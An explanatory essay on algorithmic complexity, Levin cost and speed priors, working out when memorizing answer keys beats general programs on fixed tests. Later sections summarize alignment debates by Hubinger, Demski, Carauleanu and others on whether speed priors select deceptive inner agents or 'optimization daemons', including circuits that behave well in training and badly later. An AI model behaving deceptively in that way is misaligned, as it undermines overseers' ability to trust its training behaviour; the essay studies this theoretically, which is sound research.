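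The reason is easiest to see when the source is deterministic. At the start, the weights of all programs add up to at most 1. If the mixture gives the correct next bit probability p, the programs that survive have p times the previous total weight. The source always survives, so the total can't fall below the source's own weight, 2^-k. Each time the mixture gives the correct bit a probability below one half, the total more than halves, which can happen at most k times. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* uses a similar argument to show that the number of prediction errors is on the order of the sequence's complexity.

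Programs that memorize data can therefore distort the mixture's predictions only for a limited time. Suppose the source is 1,000 bits long and its first 1,000 bits of output have no shorter description. A program that stores the first 500 bits and then continues differently is about 500 bits long. It has about 2^500 times the weight of the source, so the mixture can't yet predict what comes next. A program that stores the first 1,010 bits is about 1,010 bits long, and the source has about 1,000 times its weight. After 1,100 bits, the ratio is about 2^100. Memorizing programs lose their advantage once the number of bits seen exceeds the complexity of the source, just as a stored answer key does once it is longer than g.

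Cheats that store nothing can survive much longer. The eight-bit counter agrees with the addition rule until a sum exceeds 255. On a reference computer where the counter is the shorter program, the mixture gives it more weight than the rule until the first such sum, when the correct answer eliminates it. Solomonoff's bound limits the total loss from such programs, but not when it occurs. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* points out that because this total is finite, later losses must eventually become small. It also bounds the remaining losses, using the complexity of the source given the data already seen, plus a correction. A search with a fixed test receives no more correct answers after the test ends, so it can't discard the counter later.

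A test requires predicting only the answers. If the mixture is applied to a single sequence of alternating questions and answers, Solomonoff's bound depends on the complexity of both together. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from color films in video files. The rule for separating them should be fairly simple, but a realistic model of which films exist would be very complex. They prove that the total error on the answers can grow without limit, though slowly, even if every answer is 0. This requires a sequence of questions that no program could generate.

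The problem disappears if the programs receive the questions as input and predict only the answers. The sum of the probabilities that the mixture gives to wrong yes-or-no answers is then at most k × ln 2 plus a constant, where k is the complexity of the rule alone. For a million-bit rule, the k × ln 2 term is about 693,000 for any choice of questions. With yes-or-no answers, the crossover for a general program of the same length is a million questions, so memorization loses its advantage at a similar scale in both calculations.

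Another predictor can outperform the mixture only to the extent that it contains information about the data. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of a program with the test set written into it, and prove that no short program can create such information out of nothing. A forecaster cannot obtain this program before seeing the answers, but a search with a fixed test can find it, because the search compares every candidate with the correct answers and keeps one that matches.

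### When the reference computer decides the result

If an interpreter between two reference computers takes i bits in either direction, changing computers can make the general program up to i bits shorter and the cheat up to i bits longer, or the reverse. The gap between them changes by at most 2 × i bits, so the crossover moves by at most 2 × i / r questions. With a 10,000-bit interpreter and four-option answers, which take r = 2 bits each, the crossover could move by up to 10,000 questions. This hardly matters if the crossover is at 500,000 questions, but for a test with 1,000 questions, whose key takes 2,000 bits, the choice of computer could easily decide which program is shorter.

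The choice of computer looks like it has a larger effect on the mixture, because weights depend exponentially on length. According to *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), if the complexities of two computers differ by at most c bits, the weights they give a hypothesis can differ by a factor of up to 4^c. For c = 1,000, that factor has more than 600 digits. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, notes that a sufficiently bad choice of computer can make the error bounds arbitrarily large.

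Ebtekar and colleagues show how hard it is to rule out a bad choice of universal computer. In their example with 19 inputs, the known answers are 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Two functions that fit are x and x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with remainders taken after division by 19, but for an input of 0 they return 0 and 9. Most people find the first simpler, but the second would be the shorter program on a computer that had it as a built-in instruction. For a fixed test, someone could build one universal computer on which the general program takes one line, and another on which the answer key does.

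*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the choice of reference computer one of the outstanding problems in the field. It suggests treating the problem as a choice of encoding scheme, because it is easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a machine is. Defenders of Solomonoff's method also reply that the choice stops mattering with enough data. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that they can't combine this reply with the claim that computable approximations make the method practical, because no computable approximation converges in the same way. The reply also doesn't help with a fixed test, because the amount of data doesn't grow.

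The choice of computer matters even more for programs that act. Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, explains that changing the computer changes the number of errors in sequence prediction only by a constant, but can undermine the claim that AIXI is the best possible agent. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, but an agent's expectations affect what it tries and therefore what it observes. Dobrev's worlds are tests for agents. Bennett proposes choosing sets of rules by the range of tasks they can complete instead of by their length, and reports that this worked substantially better in experiments.

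Ebtekar and colleagues keep length as the criterion but measure it on a computer that can access all the information its user already has, including the internet. If a better programming language exists, a short command can download it, so the original choice of computer matters less. A short command can also download a pretrained language model, which could reduce g to a few hundred bits. But the answer keys of public benchmarks are online too, and a program that downloads one of them would be about as short.

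## Adding a logarithmic penalty for running time

A search that ranks programs only by length can select one that needs 10^60 steps to answer a question. The Levin cost also counts time. It is L + log2(T) bits for a program of L bits that runs for T steps. If two programs have the same length and one runs a thousand times as long, its Levin cost is only about ten bits higher.

The Levin complexity of an answer x, written Kt(x), is the lowest Levin cost of any program that produces x. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) also defines a conditional version, Kt(x|y), in which the program receives y as input and the length of y is not counted. This version suits a test because the test supplies the questions, so no program has to store them. Leonid Levin's *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*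 (1984) proves that, for every problem whose answers a fast program can check, trying candidate answers in order of their Kt given the question is as fast as any other method, up to a constant factor.

### The new crossover point

Let T1 be the number of steps the lookup table needs for the whole test, and T2 the number the general program needs. Their Levin costs are equal when n × r + c + log2(T1) = g + log2(T2), which gives

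n = (g − c + log2(T2/T1)) / r.

The penalty adds one term to the earlier formula, the logarithm of how much slower the general program is. If it is 2^30 (about a billion) times slower, the penalty is 30 bits, the same as the space needed to store fifteen four-option answers. For a general program of a million bits, this moves the crossover from 500,000 questions to 500,015.

| How much slower the general program is | Bits lost | Extra four-option questions needed |
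|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 10 | 5 |
| 2^30 times | 30 | 15 |
| 2^100 times | 100 | 50 |
| 2^1,000,000 times | 1 million | 500,000 |

The running-time penalty also applies to programs that memorize answers. The most compact retrieval structure reads about half of its stored string to answer a question. If the string is a million bits long, that takes about 500,000 steps per question, which adds about 19 bits to the program's Levin cost.

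The last row describes a short program that finds a general program by running through all million-bit programs. It ranks very high when length alone counts, but its Levin cost is no better than that of a fast million-bit general program. A logarithmic penalty therefore hardly affects programs that are merely slow, but it cancels most of the advantage of a short program that searches for a general one.

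### Two speed priors

A speed prior gives less weight to programs that take longer. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the original one in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), a paper on the probabilities of different possible universes, and later devoted a separate paper to it, *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002). He wanted everything that takes more than t steps to compute to have a total probability inversely proportional to t.

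Schmidhuber built the prior on an algorithm called FAST, which is Levin search without the test. Phase i corresponds to a round with a time budget of 2^i steps, and a program of L bits gets 2^(i−L) of them. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, so he gives phase i the weight 2^-i, half that of the previous phase. A program of L bits that prints x during a phase adds 2^-L times that phase's weight to the probability of x.

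Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, worked out what this amounts to for a single program that prints x in T steps:

1. The program first succeeds in the phase where 2^(i−L) reaches T. The number of this phase is L + log2(T), rounded up, which is the program's Levin cost to the nearest whole bit above.
2. In that phase it adds 2^-i × 2^-L. Since 2^-i is about 2^-L / T, the product is about 2^-2L / T. Rounding can make it smaller, but by less than a factor of two.
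3. It succeeds again in every later phase and adds half as much each time. All these additions together come to twice the first one.

The program's total weight is therefore between one and two times 2^-2L / T. For example, a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps first succeeds in phase 30, where it gets 1,024 steps. It adds 2^-50 in that phase and 2^-49 over all phases, while 2^-2L / T is slightly more than 2^-50.

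Length counts twice because a longer program finishes in a later phase, which has less weight, and then gets a smaller share of that weight. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) writes the contribution as 2^-(i+L), which shows the double count because i already includes L. Schmidhuber also describes how to draw programs at random with these weights. A computer tosses a coin until it gets heads, and if this takes i tosses, it sets a time limit of 2^i steps. It then runs a program whose bits come from further tosses, halving the limit each time the program reads another bit. Each bit of the program therefore has a one-half chance of being right and also halves the time available.

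Filan and his coauthors proposed a second speed prior that counts length once. It gives a program the weight 2^-L / T, which is 2 to the power of minus its Levin cost. In bits, the two penalties are:

| Prior | Penalty in bits | Slowdown that cancels out one bit of length |
|---|---|---|
| Filan, Hutter and Leike | L + log2(T) | 2 times |
| Schmidhuber | 2 × L + log2(T) | 4 times |

Schmidhuber's prior is thus the more lenient of the two toward slow programs, if they are short. Under his prior, each four-option answer adds four bits to a table's penalty instead of two, so only about eight extra questions are enough to offset the slowness of a general program that takes 2^30 times as long to run.

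Under both priors, the fastest programs for a sequence get nearly all the weight as the sequence grows. Suppose one program prints the first n bits of a sequence in n^2 steps, while another takes n steps but is 20 bits longer. The faster program has more weight after about a million bits under the newer prior, and after about a trillion under Schmidhuber's.

### A test with ten keys

Suppose a test has ten questions. Each describes a lock, a fast rule that accepts exactly one 40-bit key, and the answer is that key. The keys are unrelated.

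A lookup table stores the ten keys in 400 bits, plus c bits of code. Another program, with s bits of code, takes the rule from the question and tries 40-bit numbers until one fits. Ten searches take at most 10 × 2^40 trials, or about 2^43.3. If each trial takes one step, the penalty for running time is at most about 43 bits. The search program's code length plus this penalty is then about s + 43 bits, compared with a total of at least c + 400 for the table. The search program has the lower total unless its code is more than about 357 bits longer than the table's.

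A real trial would take more than one step, but even 1,000 steps per trial would add only ten bits to the search program's penalty. On a computer that performs a billion steps per second, the ten searches would take about three hours with one-step trials and about four months with 1,000-step trials. The table would answer immediately but fail on an eleventh lock. The search program is the general one because it opens any lock of this kind.

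We add the running times before taking the logarithm, so the penalty for ten searches is barely larger than for one, whereas a table grows by the full 40 bits with each key. Two keys take 80 bits to store, but searching for both adds a penalty of only 41 bits. An eleventh key adds 40 bits to the table but about a seventh of a bit to the search penalty.

With a single key, this advantage disappears. The table stores 40 bits and the search takes 2^40 steps, so under the newer prior the two programs have equal penalties, ignoring the rest of their code. Under Schmidhuber's prior, the penalty is 80 bits for the stored key and still 40 for the search.

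| Test and prior | Table | Search |
|---|---|---|
| One key, Filan, Hutter and Leike | 40 + c | 40 + s |
| One key, Schmidhuber | 80 + 2c | 40 + 2s |
| Ten keys, Filan, Hutter and Leike | 400 + c | 43 + s |
| Ten keys, Schmidhuber | 800 + 2c | 43 + 2s |

Schmidhuber's prior also counts code length double, so with one key it favors the search over the table only if the search's code is less than 20 bits longer. A loop that generates and checks candidates might well need more than that. With ten keys, the margin is easily large enough for such a loop.

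The search program relies on the questions containing the locks and on each lock opening separately. A rule that singles out one 40-bit key takes about 40 bits to write down, so a program that had to store ten such rules would be as long as the table. If a single lock opened only when all ten keys were right, the search would take up to 2^400 steps and incur a penalty of up to 400 bits, the same number needed to store the keys.

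The earlier test with 1,000 factoring questions has both features. Trying every possible factor takes about 2^510 steps, which no computer could carry out, but this adds only 510 bits to the program's Levin cost, while the answer key needs 500,000 bits. A faster factoring method that needed 1,000 more bits of code would have a higher Levin cost, even if it gave every answer instantly. The penalty can therefore favour a general program that is too slow to use.

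Most exam questions don't come with a lock, so on an ordinary exam the stored answers keep their advantage up to the crossover.

### Searching for an answer or storing it

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* that searching for an answer and storing it incur the same penalty. He was concerned with "optimization daemons", intelligent agents with their own goals that a search might find by accident while looking for a program that does a difficult task. He called his argument "very fake" and hoped it might inspire real mathematics.

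Demski assumes that an agent can be intelligent in only two ways. It can search by brute force, or it can have built-in knowledge that shortens the search, with each bit of knowledge halving the time. A program that stores the first j bits of the 40-bit key has 2^(40−j) candidates left to try. Its penalty is j bits for the stored knowledge and 40 − j bits for the running time, so the total is 40 for any j. If the same holds for the solution to any task, a program that finds the solution by searching can't have more weight than a program that contains it. An agent is then at most as likely as a solution that involves no agent, which Demski admits "may be a rather sad conclusion".

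He uses the penalty that counts length once, and the tie depends on that. Under Schmidhuber's prior, storing j bits of the key gives a total penalty of 2 × j + 40 − j, or 40 + j, which is lowest when nothing is stored. The tie also depends on searching for only one key. With ten keys, storing j bits of each gives a total of about 43 + 9 × j under either prior's time penalty if length counts once, which is also lowest when nothing is stored. Demski's argument applies to an agent that searches once for a complete policy and then follows it. An agent that works out each answer separately can reuse its code, so on a long test its penalty is much lower than that of a list of all the answers it would find.

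One reply to the post disputes the assumption, using systems of linear equations as an example. Every unknown is 0 or 1, and a sum counts only as even (0) or odd (1). Take x + y = 1, y + z = 1 and x + y + z = 0. Brute force tries up to eight combinations. Gaussian elimination, the standard method, subtracts the first equation from the third, which leaves z = 1. The second equation then gives y = 0, and the first gives x = 1.

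For n unknowns, brute force takes up to 2^n trials, while Gaussian elimination takes on the order of n^3 steps, according to *Solving Large Sparse Linear Systems over Finite Rings*, a section of a cryptography textbook. With 40 unknowns, elimination takes about 2^16 steps instead of 2^40, which lowers the time penalty by 24 bits but may not offset the extra code. With 1,000 unknowns, it takes about 2^30 steps, a penalty of 30 bits. The penalty for brute force is 1,000 bits, and storing the solution also takes 1,000 bits. The elimination code stays the same length as the system grows, so on any reference computer it has the lowest total of code length and time penalty once the systems are large enough. It contains no information about any particular solution, and its speed doesn't come from thousands of bits of advice.

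The same commenter found Demski's assumption more plausible for NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Solving linear equations becomes NP-hard if the equations may also contain products of two unknowns. If intelligence were like solving such problems, the commenter argued, every intelligent agent would need an enormously long program, and there would be no better way to build one than brute force. This is close to Kosoy's conjecture that AGI has high Levin complexity. The commenter thought that NP-hard problems were probably a bad model of intelligence.

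Another reply tests the assumption on humans, whom Demski describes as smart searchers with advice from evolution in their genes. The commenter puts the human genome at about 4 billion bits and the total number of times human neurons have fired at about 10^36. On a logarithmic scale, all that thinking adds only 120 bits, so under Demski's assumption humanity couldn't produce anything that takes much more than 4 billion bits to specify. Yet people have written far more than that. The commenter estimates that the need to make sense determines more than half of the content of 20 gigabytes (160 billion bits) of human text.

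A third participant objected that the advice could be a short learning algorithm, which can produce a great deal of apparent optimization. For instance, 20 gigabytes of the letter "a" would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance, but a few bits are enough to specify it. The calculation also leaves out everything people have learned from their surroundings, which their genes don't have to encode. Still, the calculation does show that built-in advice and thinking time, traded one for one, can't account for what humans do.

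Demski thought it most likely that some kinds of intelligence don't look like search. If so, a program that is both short and fast can beat the stored solution, and the program search favors it. For a fixed test, general competence can then win well before the crossover for brute force, provided a method like Gaussian elimination exists for the questions at hand.

### Logarithmically many errors

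Filan and his coauthors also proved a bound on the errors made when predicting with a speed prior. Their predictor works like Solomonoff's mixture, but it uses a speed prior's weights and always picks the more probable next bit. With either speed prior, its number of errors in the first n bits grows no faster than the logarithm of n on any deterministic sequence that some program can compute in polynomial time (for example, n^2 or n^5 steps for n bits, but not 2^n).

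The counting argument for Solomonoff's mixture gives an explicit limit here too. Each error at least halves the total weight, which can't fall below the weight of the correct program. Under the prior that counts length once, that weight is 2^-L / T if the program has L bits and has needed T steps so far. The number of errors is therefore at most

L + log2(T),

the Levin cost of the correct program. For Schmidhuber's prior, the same argument gives 2 × L + log2(T).

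Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints n bits in n^2 steps. Ranking by length alone gives a limit of 1,000 errors. With the time penalty, the mixture makes at most about 1,040 errors over the first million bits and 1,060 over the first billion, so the penalty adds very little. Under Schmidhuber's prior, the limits are about 2,040 and 2,060.

These results count against the common belief that speed priors favour memorization. A program that only stored the data would have to guess every new bit, and on a sequence that looks random it would be wrong about half the time. If such programs dominated, the mixture would make about 500,000 errors in a million bits instead of about 1,000. As in Solomonoff's mixture, memorizing programs lose their advantage once their total penalty, for length and running time, exceeds that of the program that computes the sequence. That program's running time adds only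 its logarithm to the penalty. Penalties proportional to running time or circuit size can have a different effect.

Writing the limit as a logarithm hides the length of the correct program, though, and Filan and his coauthors point out that their constants depend on the environment. If the program is a million bits long, the limit is over a million errors, which allows the mixture to get every answer wrong on a test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions.

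The theorems also aren't about which program ranks first. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the general principle. A predictor's loss is the sum of −log2(p) over the whole sequence, where p is the probability it gave to the bit that came next. For any choice of starting weights, a mixture's loss exceeds that of any program in it by at most −log2(w), where w is that program's starting weight. If a general program starts with a weight of 2^-1,000, the mixture loses at most 1,000 bits more than that program, even if some memorizing program starts with a million times as much weight. Unlike a search with a fixed test, the mixture can discard the memorizing program later.

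The theorems also require the whole sequence, including any questions in it, to come from a fast program. Giving the programs the questions as input removes this requirement, as it does for Solomonoff's mixture. The limit is then the Levin complexity of the rule that produces the answers.

The known guarantees for the two priors differ on random data. If a polynomial-time program can compute the probabilities of the next bit, at least up to a constant factor, the predictor that counts length once can be expected to make few more errors than a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Over n bits, the expected excess grows at most like the square root of n × log(n). The proof fails for Schmidhuber's prior, which counts length twice. A record of n coin tosses has a probability of 2^-n, and a program that prints it has to contain about n random bits. Counting those bits twice reduces the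 guaranteed weight to about 2^-2n, so the resulting limit on errors grows in proportion to n. Filan and colleagues suspected that Schmidhuber's prior has no comparable guarantee for random sequences, but they left the question open.

### The running time of the predictor

A predictor based on either speed prior is a program with its own Levin cost, and it can't run in polynomial time on every sequence. If it did, another polynomial-time program could run it and output the opposite of each prediction. The predictor would be wrong every time on that sequence, which contradicts the theorem's logarithmic bound on its errors. The same argument shows that no computable predictor learns every computable sequence.

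Computing Schmidhuber's prior takes exponential time in the worst case. Filan and his coauthors prove an upper limit of about 2^(2n) steps for a sequence of n bits, which adds about 2n bits to the Levin cost, twice as many as storing the sequence would. Their limit for the newer prior is doubly exponential. But if a program of L bits computes the sequence in polynomial time, predicting the next bit with Schmidhuber's prior takes only about 2^(2L) steps times a polynomial in n. For a fixed program this is polynomial time, and it adds roughly 2L bits to the predictor's Levin cost, plus a term logarithmic in n.

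On a single sequence, a search would therefore do better to select the L-bit program. If a test contains k sequences that need k unrelated programs of L bits each, storing the programs takes k × L bits. The general predictor's total, including the penalty for running time, is still about 2 × L bits plus the length of its own code, because the running times are added before the logarithm is taken, as with the ten keys. If L is large, the predictor has a lower total than the stored programs from about three sequences on. It needs enough of each sequence before the test starts counting mistakes, because it may make up to about 2 × L errors while it is still learning.

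## Heavier speed penalties and giant lookup tables

When a penalty grows with the logarithm of running time, running a billion times longer adds only 30 bits to a program's penalty. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, use the term "speed prior" for a wider family of penalties, many of them much harsher. Evan Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) describes this family. Some combine a program's length with its running time. Others apply to logic circuits and combine circuit size (the number of gates) with circuit depth (the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output).

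A program's running time can be measured by its worst case or its average. According to *Deception I ain't got time for that*, a "max speed prior" favours the program with the least computation available for any single task, while an "average-case speed prior" favours the one that uses the least on average. A program that answers 99% of questions in 10 steps and the rest in a million steps has an average of about 10,000 steps and a worst case of a million.

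The table shows the penalty for memorizing the answers to a test of n yes-or-no questions when the answers have no pattern and each computation step adds one bit. It leaves out the code that retrieves the answers.

| What the penalty counts | Cost of the lookup table | When a general program costs less |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per question | Steps to read the question | Only if it needs even fewer steps |
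| Length plus steps per question | n bits plus those steps | When n exceeds its length plus its extra steps |
| Length plus steps for the whole test | n bits plus n times those steps | Only on a long test, and only if it needs less than one extra step per question |
| Circuit depth | About log2(n) plus log2(question length) | Only if its circuit is even shallower |
| Circuit size | About n / log2(n) gates, plus gates to identify the question | When its circuit has fewer gates than that |

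### Charging for every step

A general program of a million bits is as long as a lookup table for 500,000 four-option questions, at two bits per answer. If programs are ranked by length alone, the general program ranks above the table on any longer test. Suppose the ranking also adds a one-bit penalty for each step per question, and the general program takes a million more steps per question than the table. The test must then have more than a million questions before the general program ranks higher. With a billion more steps per question, it must have more than about 500 million.

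If the penalty counts the steps for the whole test, there may be no crossover. Each new question adds two bits to the table, and it adds one bit to the general program's penalty for each extra step that program needs. The program therefore never catches up if it needs two or more extra steps per question, and almost any real computation needs more than that. At a millionth of a bit per step, the program could take just under two million extra steps per question and still catch up.

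When only time counts, a lookup table can be any length without penalty. A Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, reads one symbol per step and follows a list of rules. Its designer can write an entire lookup table into the rules, so that the symbols read so far determine which rule comes next. At the end of the question, the machine reaches a rule that prints the stored answer. This takes about as many steps as the question has symbols, however many entries the table has.

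Hubinger notes that time alone can't define a prior over Turing machines. Infinitely many machines have the same running time, so if they all got the same weight, the weights would add up to infinity. The prior also has to depend on the machine's length, and someone has to choose how much time and length each count. Circuits don't have this problem, because only finitely many have a given number of gates.

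### Colliding spheres and unrolled loops

In assessing proposals to keep AI systems honest by penalizing computation time, Hubinger objected that with a strong enough penalty on time or depth, "you just get a lookup table that memorizes everything". He also gave two examples of how a milder penalty can still select a cheat that doesn't store any answers.

In one example, a program has to predict the motion of perfect spheres bouncing around inside a cube. During training, most spheres collide only with close neighbours. A search that prefers short programs finds a general rule for collisions between any two spheres, because restricting the rule to neighbours takes extra code. If the search prefers fast programs instead, it finds the restricted rule, which fails once the spheres mix.

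Suppose there are 1,000 spheres and each has ten neighbours. The general rule checks 499,500 pairs at every moment, while the restricted rule needs at most 10,000 checks. If each check takes one step, the general rule is about 50 times slower, which adds fewer than six bits under a logarithmic penalty. The code that picks out neighbours probably takes more than six bits, so the general rule has the lower total. Under a penalty of one bit per step, the restricted rule has the lower total, because the general rule's speed penalty is at least 489,500 bits larger for each moment it predicts.

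Hubinger's other example is loop inlining, or unrolling. A program that adds two numbers digit by digit has to check after each digit whether any are left. If no number in the test has more than three digits, a program can contain three copies of the adding step and skip the checks. This program is longer and faster, but it fails on four-digit numbers. Circuits have no loops, so every circuit is unrolled in this sense. A circuit that adds eight-bit numbers has no wires for a ninth bit, so a circuit can be general only in the sense that it is right for every input of a fixed length.

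But Hubinger also argues that with circuit size as the penalty, the program for the spheres should still handle collisions at new positions within a neighbourhood, and that it should learn the full rule if the training data include enough mixing. He adds that comparing speed priors with an ideal preference for short programs is unfair, because nobody can implement that ideal.

He finds a similar split in nature. The basic equations of particle physics fit on a page but take an enormous amount of computation to simulate, and there is no sign that nature uses the faster approximations physicists have found. Brains, by contrast, have a lot of memory but are slow at long chains of computation, so storing information is much easier for them than serial thinking. A speed prior might therefore be a good guide to things that evolved to save energy, even if it is a poor guide to fundamental physics.

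### How long a lookup takes

One commenter on Hubinger's post argued that a penalty on depth doesn't always favor a lookup table. A table with n entries needs a circuit about log2(n) gates deep, but reporting the last bit of a number takes only one wire, so the penalty would favor the wire. Hubinger replied that he was assuming a task that needs more depth than a lookup, which he considered a very mild assumption for realistic tasks.

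For a fixed test, he is probably right. Suppose the test has a million questions of 10,000 bits each. A lookup-table circuit can compare a question with all the stored ones at the same time. Each comparison combines 10,000 bits in pairs, which takes 14 layers of gates, and combining the million results takes another 20. With one more layer for inverting bits, the table is 35 gates deep. Any circuit whose answer depends on all 10,000 bits must be at least 14 gates deep, so a general circuit is shallower than the table only if its depth is close to that minimum. Some general circuits are that shallow, such as circuits for adding numbers, whose depth can be made to grow only with the logarithm of the number of digits.

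The commenter replied to Hubinger that an agent that thinks for t steps also receives about t bits of sensory data. A table for every possible history of t bits has 2^t entries and needs a depth of about t, so it is no faster than the agent. This is a good argument against a table that covers every situation, but a table for a fixed test needs only the histories that occur in the test.

The same commenter also proposed a penalty for the distance signals travel. The volume a signal can reach in time t grows with t^3, so finding one of n entries takes time proportional to the cube root of n. If heat limits how densely gates can be packed, the time is proportional to the square root of n instead. For a trillion entries, the base-2 logarithm is about 40, the cube root is 10,000 and the square root is a million. Under such a penalty, a computation of a few thousand steps could beat a giant table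 on speed alone.

*Should we rely on the speed prior for safety?* (Carauleanu, 2021) also assumes that lookup time grows with the logarithm of the number of entries. A reader, leogao, objected that a hash table takes constant time because it calculates an entry's position from the question itself. Carauleanu answered that a hash of fixed length eventually gives two entries the same position, so the hashes have to get longer as the table grows. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, pointed out that a program can't answer faster than it reads the question and writes the answer. Reading time already grows at least logarithmically with the number of entries, since n different questions can't all be shorter than about log2(n) bits. But the general program usually has to read the question too, so reading time seldom gives it an advantage over the table.

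### Every gate counts

Circuit size treats tables much more severely, because every stored answer needs hardware. In 1949, Claude Shannon worked out how much. Beame and Sabharwal (2004), in *Circuit Complexity and the Polytime Hierarchy*, give the proof, which compares the number of small circuits with the number of possible tables. For functions that turn 20 input bits into a yes or no, it goes like this:

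1. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible inputs, each with its own answer. That makes 2^1,048,576 different functions.
2. A circuit of S gates is a list of each gate's type and its two inputs. Because the order of the list doesn't matter, about 5.5 + log2(S) bits per gate are enough.
3. For 49,000 gates, this comes to about 1,033,000 bits, so there are at most about 2^1,033,000 circuits of that size or smaller.
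4. Fewer than one function in 2^15,000 can have such a circuit.

Almost all functions of m input bits need about 2^m / m gates, which is 52,429 for 20 bits. Oleg Lupanov proved in 1965 that no function needs many more than that. A simple table circuit has a separate detector for each input whose answer is yes and combines the results, which can take around m × 2^m gates, or 21 million for 20 bits. Lupanov's construction needs far fewer because many entries share gates. Tonon (2025), in *On the Incompressibility of Truth With Application to Circuit Complexity*, describes the result as an "optimized lookup table" and notes that for most functions no circuit does much better, which means that the general program for such a function is a table.

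The count also works for tables that don't cover every input of a given length. *The Hardest Explicit Construction* (2021) states that some tables of N one-bit entries need more than N / (2 × log2(N)) gates, which is within a factor of about two of the worst case. Memorizing n patternless yes-or-no answers therefore takes around n / log2(n) gates, plus extra gates to identify the question. Ignoring those extra gates, a general circuit of a million gates is smaller than the table once there are more than about 25 million questions.

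Cheating takes far fewer gates when the passing mark is low. Shannon's argument also applies to circuits that only do better than guessing, and *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* (2025) reports that a construction by Andreev, Clementi and Rolim matches the limit in this case too. The number of gates needed shrinks roughly with the square of the advantage over guessing, so a circuit with a tenth of the advantage needs one or two hundredths of the gates, as long as the table is large.

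Measuring a program by circuit size also penalizes running time. Beame and Sabharwal cite a theorem by Pippenger and Fischer by which a program of T steps can be converted into a circuit of about T × log2(T) gates. Using circuit size reverses the result of the ten-lock test, where a program that tries every 40-bit key beats the table under a logarithmic penalty. A circuit can't repeat a step, so the search needs separate gates for each of the 2^40 candidate keys, of which there are more than a trillion. A table of ten keys needs at most a few hundred gates for the keys, plus those that recognize the locks. Even if each candidate took one gate to check, the search circuit would be larger than the stored keys until the test had about a trillion locks.

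### Learning or hard-coding

The comments on another post by Hubinger, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, also include a dispute over whether the smallest circuit memorizes. The post is about whether the smallest circuit that solves a task could contain a system that behaves well in training and badly later. Hubinger's argument requires a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit contains a learning algorithm. His example is problems of the form "classify this image according to this training data".

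He concedes in a footnote that the smallest circuit will probably look like a lookup table at first. But he argues that a learning algorithm takes a constant amount of time per problem, while a table grows with each problem it has to cover. After some finite number of problems, the learning algorithm should need the smaller circuit.

Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, found this strange. People use machine learning because they don't know how to write the finished program directly. The fastest program would have the results of learning hard-coded, for example as nested conditions that identify the task and run the best policy for it. Shah also noted that in a deterministic environment, a table only has to store the best sequence of actions, which takes 100 bits for a hundred steps with two possible actions each. A table that covers every possible history, like those in Altair's set-up,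 is vastly larger.

Hubinger replied that the smallest circuit is different from the fastest program, and that a giant table would definitely not be the smallest circuit. Even on speed alone, he thought some sets of tasks were too large for a table. For example, he would be surprised if anything found the lowest point of any bowl-shaped (convex) function faster than gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step downhill. He doubted that looking up the answer in a huge table would be quick enough, but wasn't sure.

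Shah at first defended treating running time and circuit size alike, because a Turing machine could simulate a circuit one gate at a time, taking time proportional to the circuit's size. He later withdrew this argument because a typical speed prior doesn't use such a machine. He also accepted that a lookup table can't handle infinitely many inputs, so the fastest solution in that case wouldn't be a table. He still expected it to consist of good heuristics that solve the problem directly, with learning used only when nobody knows enough to write those heuristics down.

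Christiano explained the difference in a comment on Carauleanu's post. A program can store a big table and use only the part it needs, which he called adaptive computation, whereas a circuit has to include every gate whether or not a given question needs it. He agreed that with unlimited adaptive computation a giant table is always faster than learning. So Shah is right about pure speed on a finite test, while Hubinger is right about circuit size once the test is long enough.

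Carauleanu, who wrote his post under Hubinger's guidance, tried to show that learning can win even when time counts separately from length. He estimated how the costs grow with the number of tasks:

| | Length | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Giant lookup table | Linear | Logarithmic |
| Learning algorithm | Logarithmic | Constant at first, logarithmic in the limit |

In the limit, the times grow at the same rate, so the difference in length decides the result. This supports Hubinger's conclusion, but because of length rather than speed. Carauleanu doesn't derive the rates, and he recognizes that a compressed table might also grow only logarithmically, though this is impossible when the answers have no pattern.

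### Storing the common cases

Gwern, who writes about AI, replied that compressing a table well enough would amount to learning an algorithm. His example was chess endgames, for which databases store the result of every position with a few pieces left. An off-the-shelf compression program can't shrink a few petabytes of these databases much, but the programs that compute them are closer to kilobytes in size.

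He expected a penalty on both space and time to favour a program that stored the most frequent endgames in a few megabytes and calculated the others when they came up, using the stored ones to speed up the calculation. A program that had to play many board games could use the same template for each.

The form of the time penalty determines how much such a program stores. Suppose an answer takes ten bits to store and a million steps to work out. If the penalty is one bit per step of average running time, storing the answer lowers the program's total penalty when the answer comes up more than once in 100,000 questions. Under the Levin cost, storing it lowers the total only if this makes the program more than a thousand times faster. A linear penalty therefore produces large caches, which are rare under the Levin cost's logarithmic penalty. If the penalty depends on worst-case running time,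 storing common answers doesn't reduce it as long as the slowest cases remain.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a post from April 2022, describes this as an exchange rate between storing a fact and recomputing it. Its author suspects that storing usually takes fewer resources, because a search has to consider several wrong candidates before finding the right one. The post doesn't estimate the rate, but suggests doing so from the history of chess programs, where making up for a few years of better heuristics takes an exponential increase in computing power.

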